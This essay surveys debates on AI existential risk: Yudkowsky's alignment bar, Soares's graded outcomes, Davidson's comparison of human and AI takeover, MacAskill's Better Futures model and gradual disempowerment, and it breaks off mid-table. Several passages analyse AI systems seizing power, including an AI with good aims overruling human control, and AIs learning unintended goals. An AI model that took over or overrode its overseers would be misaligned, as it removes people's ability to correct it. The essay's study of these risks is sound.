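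Some critics think that discussing extinction makes lesser harms harder to prevent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that it draws research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a suspicion that rich people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would reach them. Those who worry about extinction reply that their critics dismiss the risk without good arguments, and some deny that they receive an unfair share of funding.

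Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

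This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, because grant money or legislative time spent on one problem can't be spent on the other. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

How much the two causes compete depends on which policies each side wants. Bristow and colleagues find that people on both sides support many of the same proposals, including impact assessments and stronger regulation of AI companies. The causes compete more directly over research grants and open models. Open models could help defenders against ordinary attacks but could also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

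## The view that alignment to almost anyone would beat misaligned AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks nobody could currently control a superintelligence, though people who argue over who should control one usually assume that somebody could. He sets a very low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he says he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out some enormous, useful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

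Taken literally, this standard would be met by a system with a 49% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, which is about four billion expected deaths. Yudkowsky writes, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would count such a system as progress because he thinks developers are almost certain to kill everyone on their current course.

His bar doesn't depend on who gives the system its orders. A system that left people alive would pass whether it served a dictator or a democracy. Some people go further and argue that a superintelligence that reliably served almost anyone would lead to a far better future than one that served nobody. They can still care who is in charge, as long as they think it matters much less than whether alignment works at all.

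### Why the hard part comes first

Yudkowsky thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that some people survive. He thinks a team that managed this could probably bring the risk of extinction below 5% with only slightly more effort. This is surprising, since engineers often find the last few percentage points of reliability the hardest to achieve.

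One way to make sense of this view is that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to stop after killing half of them. To make it spare anyone, developers would need a way to give it an aim that still holds once it is powerful enough to do as it likes, and if they had that, they would have solved most of the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why such a method is hard to find. Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it act freely and correcting its mistakes, because a mistake could kill everyone. They have to train weaker systems in safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over to more powerful ones, though some faults may appear only in the more powerful systems. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence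 in six months. Without one, they have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

Building only weak, safe systems wouldn't help for long. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. The first would therefore have to use its system to stop the others. To show how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't recommend it. A system that could do this could also kill everyone, so its developers would be relying entirely on its aims to prevent that.

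Having only one try makes failure very damaging, but a partial success could still leave much work to do. If training tends to give AI systems aims that are roughly right but flawed, there could be many outcomes between extinction and full alignment, and developers might spend years unable to get past partial alignment. Whose aims the systems served would then matter long before anyone had solved alignment.

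Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think the future depends almost entirely on whether people learn how to build a superintelligence before they learn how to build an aligned one. If they do, everyone dies, including the heads of the AI companies. Solving alignment first would give everyone a utopia, and the heads of the companies wouldn't get a much better one than anyone else. Missing out on utopia would lose most of the value at stake, while getting the wrong utopia would lose very little. On this view, the people racing to build superintelligence are acting against their own interests, so it makes more sense to persuade them than to fight them.

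This argument is convincing about extinction, which would also kill the people running AI companies. But it also assumes that whoever launches an aligned superintelligence would use it to give everyone a good life. Its proponents say this about the developers who seem likely to succeed today. It might not be true of a government or a thief who took the system from them.

### Seven grades of future

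To say how much the choice of ruler matters, we need a scale with more outcomes than utopia and death. In 2022, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, worked with his colleague Rob Bensinger on a seven-grade scale for what happens to all of the universe that people could in principle reach. Soares then gave odds for each grade, though he called the odds rough, unstable and off the cuff.

The table converts two sets of his odds into percentages. Both assume that humans somehow never build superintelligence or greatly increase their own intelligence. The third column also assumes that humans keep control of their future, while the fourth allows for the chance that aliens take control.

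| Grade | Meaning | Humans keep control | Aliens may take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the value the future could have | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
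| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The last column is much worse because Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose to a species that had it. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens end up in control, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans do.

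If misaligned AI almost always produces an unconscious meh, his odds also imply that aliens with aligned superintelligence would have about a 40% chance of a pretty good future and roughly a 25% chance of each kind of meh. They would reach either kind of utopia only a few per cent of the time.

Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence built by humans to do worse than the aliens. He thinks it would, by default, kill everyone and fill the universe with something like tiny, pointless molecular shapes, which would be an "unconscious meh". Evolution shaped both humans and aliens to survive and reproduce, and perhaps to live in groups, so they might care about some of the same things, whereas developers select an AI for whatever makes it capable. Soares is also about 90% confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated misaligned superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. This estimate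 has a large effect on his ranking, but he doesn't give a full argument for it.

His top-ranked future is one in which humans aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse. This is compatible with the third column's 82% chance of some kind of utopia, because "weak utopia" covers an enormous range. A universe of happy human civilisations might have 90% of the best possible value, or less than 1%.

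Soares's four scenarios don't include a dictator with an aligned superintelligence. He requires more of an "aligned" AI than doing what its makers or users intend. But his reasoning suggests that a dictator might rank above aliens, let alone an AI whose goal is to make molecular shapes, because a dictator is human and probably has more in common with other people than either does.

This shared background could also make a dictator more dangerous. Soares points out that the best and the worst alien futures would probably both come from conscious aliens, because their aims are more likely to involve conscious experience. The same is true of people, so a cruel ruler might want to hurt others, while an AI that cares only about molecular shapes would not.

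### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note. In the original version, he wrote more bluntly that he leaned "towards preferring AI even conditional on takeover".

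One of Davidson's reasons is that developers train AI systems to be kind. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from doing so. Society punishes some bad behaviour but can't watch everyone all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training, and they put a lot of effort into rewarding it for being helpful, harmless and honest. He thinks today's systems are already more patient, honest and selfless than people are.

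He also expects the kind of person who would seize the world to be much worse than average. Such people are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, traits that developers would try not to encourage in an AI. An AI with strange aims might use the universe's resources for nothing of value, but it probably wouldn't torture its old enemies.

Davidson also thinks competence matters a great deal. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely clever, so it would be less likely than a human dictator to ruin the future by mishandling a threat or a dangerous technology. This is probably the weakest of his reasons, as he partly admits, because a dictator with an aligned superintelligence could ask it for advice. The AI would have the advantage in competence only if the dictator were too proud or suspicious to listen.

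On LessWrong, an online forum, readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that a human ruler would at least want other people to exist. Once people have food and shelter, much of what they want, such as love, admiration or fear, comes from other people. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many possible AI aims would cause extinction as a side effect. Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone is a separate dispute.

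Another reader answered that no ruler has ever had as much power as a superintelligence would give. Past conquerors needed some people's help, so they had to treat those people well. Hitler, for example, protected his inner circle while he murdered millions of others. A ruler with a superintelligence would need nobody's help, and might prefer AI companions that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient than people.

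Most rulers still seem likely to keep some people alive. But this is much better evidence against extinction than against dystopia, because a ruler who enjoys being feared has a reason to keep people alive and frightened.

Abundance is a better reason for hope. Suppose an aligned superintelligence makes the world economy 10,000 times larger, and the ruler keeps 99.9% of it. Everyone else would still share ten times what the whole world produces today. Davidson adds that ruthless people often harm others to get something, and a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to. One LessWrong reader objected that people's wants tend to grow with their wealth, and that the rich seldom give much of it to strangers. Even a slightly generous ruler could make everyone else rich, but might not give them freedom or safety.

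One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought that tyrants have terrible plans for the people around them but seldom care what happens in other galaxies. Most of the universe might then turn out well, with the worst conditions where the ruler could see them. Another reader asked why a tyrant would let anyone settle those galaxies instead of sending machines to store the galaxies' energy and keep him alive for as long as possible. If most of the future's value lies in space, what he does with other galaxies could matter more than how he treats people on Earth.

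Several readers thought that people would have a better chance of recovering from human rule than from rule by misaligned AI, because a dictator can die or have a change of heart. Davidson replies that the dictator would ask a superintelligence how to stay in power. If a dictatorship could last forever, human rule would lose much of this advantage.

### What a takeover says about the training

If an AI seizes power, its developers' attempt to align it has failed. This is a problem for anyone who expects a ruling AI to be kind because its developers trained it to be.

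Davidson illustrates the problem with two bell curves. He expects the average AI to have better values than the average person, but he is much less certain about AI values, so the AI curve is wider. If only those with very bad values try to take over, the AIs that try can therefore be worse rulers than the people who try.

For example, suppose we score values so that kinder ones score higher, and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the average score among those who do would be about −2.4 for people and −3.6 for AI systems. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI could be kinder than people on average and still make a worse ruler.

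Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple, because bad values are only one reason to seize power. An AI that cares about everyone's happiness might take over because it thinks it could make people happier, unless it also respects law, property and human control. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to instil this respect, but only moderate evidence that it had failed to instil good aims.

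How much his conclusion changes depends on how likely an AI with good aims is to take over. Suppose training has a 70% chance of giving an AI good aims, and an AI with bad aims has a 20% chance of taking over.

- If an AI with good aims has a 10% chance of seizing power, a takeover lowers the chance that its aims are good from 70% to about 54%.
- If an AI with good aims has only a 1% chance of seizing power, a takeover lowers it to about 10%.

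Developers who successfully teach an AI to care about people would presumably also try hard to teach it not to overrule them. If these two kinds of training tend to succeed or fail together, the second case is closer to the truth. Davidson thinks one might succeed without the other, because it may be harder to make a capable system accept correction than to give it good aims.

### Whether good behaviour in training is good evidence

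Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson is right only if alignment is easy. Hubinger thought it might be easy if developers mostly trained systems to imitate human text and then gave them a little training in good behaviour. He expected them to rely much more on rewarding systems for getting results, which he considered more dangerous.

Davidson himself raises the same problem. A future system may be trained mostly on tasks such as programming, where a computer program checks whether it has succeeded. This would reward a dislike of wasted time as readily as honesty. A system with aims like these might waste much of the future, though he still expects it to create a lot that people would value. He suggests training AI programmers in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes get feedback on how they treated them.

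He also expects AI systems to care about things that people can recognise, because humans and machines learn the same high-level concepts. One LessWrong reader objected that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, researchers wanted a system to identify tumours, but it learned to identify rulers, which appeared in many of the pictures. Rulers are a human concept too, so an AI can share people's concepts and still learn the wrong goal.

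A more serious objection is that good behaviour in training, like good behaviour in tests, may reveal little about what a very capable system wants, because trainers reward the behaviour whatever the aim behind it. Davidson asks why anyone should expect a system that is always kind to stop being kind when it gains power. No test available today could settle this, because trainers can't safely give a system real power over everyone to see how it behaves.

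Experiments show that AI systems can be more generous than people when little is at stake. One reader of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected several. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human players. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to help one another over many generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up helping nobody. These are old models, and the prizes were of no use to them. The results are better evidence of how widely AI systems differ than of how any of them would rule.

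### The value of a future run by misaligned AI

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a future run by misaligned AI as worth almost nothing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who agree with them often picture a stereotype, usually an AI that turns everything into paperclips. These people assume that an AI would have alien or random preferences without extraordinary efforts to align it. If its preferences were closer to human ones, the future might be worth a lot more.

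Paul Christiano takes a position between these two. In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed, he asked which unaligned AI systems would be "good successors". He meant systems he would rather put in charge of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

Christiano separates the question of whether we should be kind to an AI from whether we should be happy for it to get what it wants. A conscious AI might deserve protection from suffering and still have worthless plans for the universe. He thinks people who imagine AI systems as our children tend to miss this. An automated PepsiCo that spreads through the galaxies and maximises something like profit would be just as accurate a picture. Developers could also make such a system seem so lovable that anyone who doubted it would look heartless.

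Christiano still thinks some unaligned systems would be good successors. His most extreme example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of the Earth. Nobody would have aligned its members' values with ours, but they would come from much the same process as we did. He can't see why small differences, such as slightly smaller planets, should make their lives or projects worthless. The example is a deliberately impractical way to build AI. It shows that a future could be valuable even if humans didn't choose its aims, but not that ordinary training would lead to such a future.

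Christiano guessed that the flourishing of an unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He said more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. He would still much prefer aligned AI, because it would give people time to work out what they want before doing anything irreversible.

One of the LessWrong replies suggests the figure should depend on why someone is asking. More work on alignment makes the most difference when developers are close to success, so we should judge its value by comparing worlds where they barely succeed with worlds where they barely fail. An almost aligned AI might keep some human values, so the future it brings about could be worth more than one brought about by a typical misaligned AI.

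### Choosing between two projects

Suppose governments can support only one of two projects to build superintelligence. Extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1.

- Project A has a 60% chance of achieving alignment, but a single ruler would control the result. The future under that ruler is worth *t*.
- Project B has a 30% chance of achieving alignment, with control shared broadly. The future it would bring is worth 0.9.

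If either project fails, everyone dies and nothing of value replaces them. Project A has an expected value of 0.6 × *t*, and project B has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Project A is better if:

0.6 × *t* > 0.27, or *t* > 0.45

The ruler's future has to be at least half as good as the shared one, because project A is twice as likely to succeed. If both projects were equally likely to succeed, project A would need a ruler whose future was worth more than 0.9. We can use this reasoning to work out how much worse a ruler we should accept in return for better odds of alignment, but it doesn't imply that who is in control is unimportant.

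The answer changes if a misaligned AI's future would have some value, *u*. Project B fails more often, so a higher *u* raises its expected value more, and project A is better only if *t* > 0.45 + 0.5 × *u*. The table gives the value *t* must exceed for several values of *u* and different chances that project B succeeds.

| Chance that project B succeeds | *u* = 0 | *u* = 0.25 | *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
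| 10% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The top-left figure is closest to Yudkowsky's outlook. If the better project is very likely to fail and failure is worth nothing, even a ruler who wastes five-sixths of the future's value is preferable to that project. The middle column is close to Christiano's guess. Someone who agrees with Davidson would go further and expect *u* to be higher than *t*, in which case aligning an AI to a person who seizes the world would be worse than letting an AI seize it.

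A small chance of a very bad ruler also matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ruler's future is worth 0.6 and a 10% chance that it is worth −1, which is as bad as the best future is good. The average is 0.44, just too low for project A to be the better choice in the original example. "Almost anyone" therefore has to exclude people who would use a superintelligence to cause suffering on a huge scale, and governments may not be able to identify those people in advance.

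The same arithmetic can make a coup seem worthwhile. Suppose a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value but prevent an AI takeover, which would lose all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%, making a human takeover more likely looks like an improvement.

This assumes that human takeovers would replace AI takeovers and free futures in proportion to how likely each was. They might mostly replace free futures, because a plotter who can't rely on other people has to rely on AI, and if the AI hands over power as instructed, alignment was probably going well anyway. The plotter might also make an AI takeover more likely by training systems to hide their loyalties, or by following plans that no human fully understands. Some of the best precautions, such as checking AI systems for hidden aims and stopping anyone from secretly altering them, protect against both kinds of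 takeover, so governments don't have to choose between the two when they adopt them.

### If an authoritarian captures the project

So far, the two projects' chances of success haven't depended on who runs them. *Alignment to Evil* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Tetraspace, considers what would happen if an authoritarian captured a project that was otherwise on course to solve alignment.

This could happen even if the world first agreed to stop building superintelligence. Governments would have to set up the agreement and would probably decide how it ended. If they used the extra time to create one careful project, an authoritarian with an army and police could take control of it. Tetraspace thinks the Chinese government would obviously win any serious dispute with the AI company DeepSeek. In the United States, Anthropic was in a dispute with the military over whether the company could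 forbid using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

Authoritarians may also be bad at alignment. Researchers need to be able to report that a method doesn't work, and a leader who fires them for it could get everyone killed. In the example above, if this lowered project A's chance of success from 60% to 30%, the ruler's future would have to be worth more than 0.9 for project A to be the better choice, so there would be no case for accepting a worse ruler.

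But authoritarian governments have succeeded at difficult technical projects. Stalin fired geneticists and promoted Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories damaged Soviet farming, but he also hired the nuclear physicists who built the Soviet atomic bomb. A ruler who understood that failure meant death would have a strong reason to hire competent people and listen to them.

If those people refused to help, the ruler might hire someone loyal but incompetent, whose AI would kill everyone, but helping might hand the world to a tyrant. Tetraspace worries that people devoted to human survival would help to prevent extinction, much as officials sometimes keep a harmful government running because they fear what would happen if it failed. A ruler who knew this could count on their help without offering anything in return. Researchers would have more bargaining power if they agreed on conditions before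 the ruler had a working system.

Tetraspace nevertheless opposes adding a "no authoritarians" condition to present campaigns for a shutdown. A shutdown would work only if the Chinese Communist Party took part, and the party wouldn't join an agreement directed against itself. Other campaigners would want their own conditions, on immigration or the environment for example, and each condition would drive some supporters away. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that they don't want to die, and can continue their other conflicts afterwards.

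This is a good argument for leaving the condition out of an agreement that only stops development. It is much weaker for an agreement that also creates a joint project, because the project's rules would determine who could give orders to the superintelligence. If nobody could later remove that person, there might be no further chance to negotiate.

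## The view that survival secures only part of what is at stake

The comparison of two projects assumed that an aligned superintelligence under shared control would give people 90% of the best possible future. But the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that humanity will achieve less than a tenth of the value it could have, even if it avoids catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from Forethought, he argues that raising this fraction deserves about as much effort as preventing extinction and AI takeover.

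### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the model behind this claim in a supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. By "best feasible" they mean a future that goes better than 99.99% of what they think could happen. The model then needs only two numbers:

- *S*, for surviving, is the chance that nothing happens by 2100 to guarantee a future worth almost nothing (within 0.001 of zero).
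- *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense.

Since failing to survive is worth roughly zero, the expected value of the future is about *S* × *F*. A takeover by machines with worthless aims would count as a failure to survive even if they kept everyone alive and comfortable. Dangers after 2100 don't affect the comparison, because MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change them and they reduce the value of both kinds of work in the same proportion.

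MacAskill illustrates the model with *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08.

- Certain survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02.
- A perfect *F* would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe.

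The first four rows of the table use values considered by MacAskill or in the supplement. The last two show the results for someone more pessimistic about survival.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
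| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Some readers complained that nobody who had studied alignment closely could put survival as high as 90%. MacAskill answered that his argument doesn't depend on that figure. If *F* is 10%, there is more to gain from flourishing than from survival as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90%. But the last row is close to Yudkowsky's outlook, in which extinction is nearly certain and success would bring something like utopia. Someone who holds that view should work almost entirely on survival.

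### Why the larger gap may not deserve more effort

Nobody can close either gap completely, so the choice between them depends on how far a year's work would move each number. With *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the value of the future. Raising *F* by an eighth of a percentage point would add the same amount. It is hard to name a project that would reliably do this, even though the smaller increase sounds easier.

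MacAskill and Trammell think the flourishing problem is about 100 times larger in scale. They guess that it is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so an extra researcher would have more left to discover. But they also guess that it is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these guesses still favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar importance, because he has little confidence in the difficulty estimate and thinks that is where the argument is most likely to fail.

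One good reason for doubt is that a new field can take years to produce anything useful, and superintelligence might arrive first. Another is that many of the problems concern things that don't exist yet, such as the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other solar systems. MacAskill and Trammell reply that AI safety once looked just as hopeless, and that researchers made progress by working on weaker versions of the problem. People could do the same here by deciding what values to give present AI systems, or who may mine asteroids. The comparison is encouraging, but AI safety is only one success, and its researchers can at least test their methods on real systems and see some of them fail.

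The supplement also argues that a world that needs rescuing may have a less valuable future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. On average the risk is 20% and *F* is 10%, as before. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save has an average *F* of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they might have expected.

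The size of this effect depends on invented numbers, and the correlation could go the other way. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than we now realise, AI takeover is more likely, but preventing it could also save a more valuable future.

### Whether a great future is a small target

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live as they like, with no war and very little suffering among animals. They think such a world could still have only a small fraction of the value of the best future.

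Most of us would resist this conclusion. Few people would give up a guarantee of that utopia for a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed utopia is treating it as worth more than 10% of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that most people's intuition conflicts with their view, but think the intuition is mistaken.

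One reason for this view, given in *No Easy Eutopia*, is that the value of the future may be the product of many factors. A society might treat humans well but mistreat digital minds, for example, or choose the wrong balance between having more people and giving each a better life. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 80% of what is possible on each, the future has only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its possible value.

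A reader of the essay pointed out that this also makes the future hard to improve, since fixing one mistake leaves all the others. MacAskill replied that it depends on whether there are five factors or a hundred. In the ten-factor example, perfecting a single factor would multiply the value of the future by 1.25, as much as raising survival from 80% to 100%. Survival is in effect an eleventh factor, so the case for working on another factor instead depends on whether that factor is easier to improve than survival.

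Their other reason is that most moral theories they find plausible are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a society that settles one galaxy and leaves the rest empty misses almost all the value it could have created. A theory could limit how good a future can be, but if it counts good and bad things separately, even a tiny amount of wrongdoing across a vast civilisation might keep the future far below that limit.

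This argument is strongest for people who already accept something like totalism. Someone who thinks possible people lose nothing by never existing has little reason to regret an empty galaxy. Even so, only large doubts about the argument would reverse the ranking. If *F* were 50% instead of 10%, with survival still at 80%, raising *F* to 100% would add four times as much value as making survival certain.

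### Whether people would aim at it

Someone who can aim can still hit a small target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people would similarly work out what makes a future good and then try to bring such a future about.

People already agree about a great deal, including the value of health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has them, someone who values pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfying their desires might think that life nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten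 metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

They also don't expect past moral progress to continue by itself, because much of it came from groups who protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

An aligned superintelligence might be the best reason for optimism. It could correct the factual mistakes behind many apparent moral disagreements, and each person could ask it to simulate what they would believe after millions of years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help, but people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions without making any mistake, or have no interest in acting on what they learned. Some readers of early drafts were so confident that people would agree that they expected even a world dictator to do roughly the right thing.

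Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. If some people care mainly about Earth and others mainly about distant galaxies, each group could get most of what it wants. Considerations like these have changed MacAskill's estimate of *F*. It was below 1% in an earlier book, rose to nearly 10%, and is now 5–10%. With survival at 80%, raising *F* from 1% to 10% cuts the advantage of perfect flourishing from about 400 times to 36. The argument still favors flourishing, but an estimate that changes this much after more thought is a poor guide to exactly how much effort to spend.

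### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025 on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. In February 2026, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) described being persuaded by MacAskill's series in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, though the pseudonymous writer was working for Forethought by then. In April, the forum spent a week on the series, and Moorhouse answered questions (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

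One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* worried about aiming for a target that people would probably miss. He preferred to improve society's ability to move towards better conditions, even if it never came near the best ones. Moorhouse agreed that some attempts at a great future would be reckless, such as giving one person all the power and hoping they choose well. He added that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be far better than the present. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would lead to similar work in practice, such as preventing concentrations of power.

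Other participants disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted an immediate pause, because AI systems are easier to train in subjects with quick, clear feedback, such as mathematics, than in philosophy. This participant worried that superintelligent advisers might therefore be much better at persuading people than at finding good values. Another replied that a pause could be perhaps ten times more useful once AI systems were capable enough to help with these problems. That depends on the systems being good enough at philosophy by then, which the first participant doubted.

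jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected that few projects predictably help survival more than flourishing or the reverse, so debating the two mostly makes its participants look out of touch. This is persuasive about work such as preventing AI-assisted coups, which could serve both aims. It is less persuasive about the rights of digital minds, which could matter enormously for flourishing and hardly at all for survival.

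### Losing control without a takeover

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the challenge into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. The second covers what can still go wrong if they succeed.

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Companies, governments and cultures have mostly served people's interests because they needed people to work, fight and take part. Once AI systems can do all this better and more cheaply, that reason disappears. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the designers would be competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent and might even end in extinction,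 because the economy would no longer need to spend resources on keeping people alive.

In the economy, AI systems would replace workers and then managers, so people would lose both wages and influence over what companies do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply, concedes that economic power would become very concentrated but argues that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If the systems do earn something, governments can tax it. This is a good answer for people who own shares, but most people own few or none.

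AI systems would produce most of what people read and watch, and many people might have AI companions. In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or having children tended to die out with their followers. In a machine economy, such beliefs could persist. People would still choose what to consume, and could see that others whom AI systems had manipulated were doing badly. But people aren't always good at noticing this, and what they want depends partly on the culture around them.

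A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI systems could help it influence what they believed. According to the reply, ordinary citizens might lose their power, but it is harder to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and if alignment works, each could have a truthful superintelligent adviser warning of the danger. The reply concludes that a future in which everyone loses power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

 

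The objection affects how to classify the danger. If a small elite kept control, people would have survived in MacAskill's sense but with a lower *F*. If nobody kept control and the machines' projects were worthless, the outcome would count as a failure to survive.

The reply also includes an attempt at the strongest case for total disempowerment. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and sometimes pursue pointless aims of their own. People who hand over more control get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Truthful advice is available, but most people don't want it and avoid AI systems that tell them unwelcome truths. More cautious people keep some of their wealth, but their share shrinks.

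*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, which could happen well before AI systems act alone. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but the teams still outperform people working alone, a growing amount of important work will reflect values that the people doing it wouldn't otherwise hold.

### Whether people would fight back

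Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a loyal AI representative might help people defend their interests but would not be enough, because companies and states would have representatives too and could afford better ones. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. Someone with a cheap AI system would have less chance against a company running the most powerful one. The company's systems could also coordinate more easily than those of millions of people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state committed to protecting their power.

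Jedlička (2026) thinks, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing their jobs or influence could lead people to organise, strike or vote for restrictions long before AI systems had replaced them.

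This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Strikes work because employers need workers, and in this scenario that need would shrink every year. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while people still had jobs, votes and a share of military power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose every realistic means of regaining influence, which takes much more than automation. A country could hand most of its work to AI systems and remain free if its citizens could still change the rules.

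### Instructions for a superintelligence

People might keep control of an obedient superintelligence and still not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would have options that humans can't imagine and that don't fit our concepts. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes. The table summarises several of his scenarios.

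| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perform only familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never learned enough to stop it |
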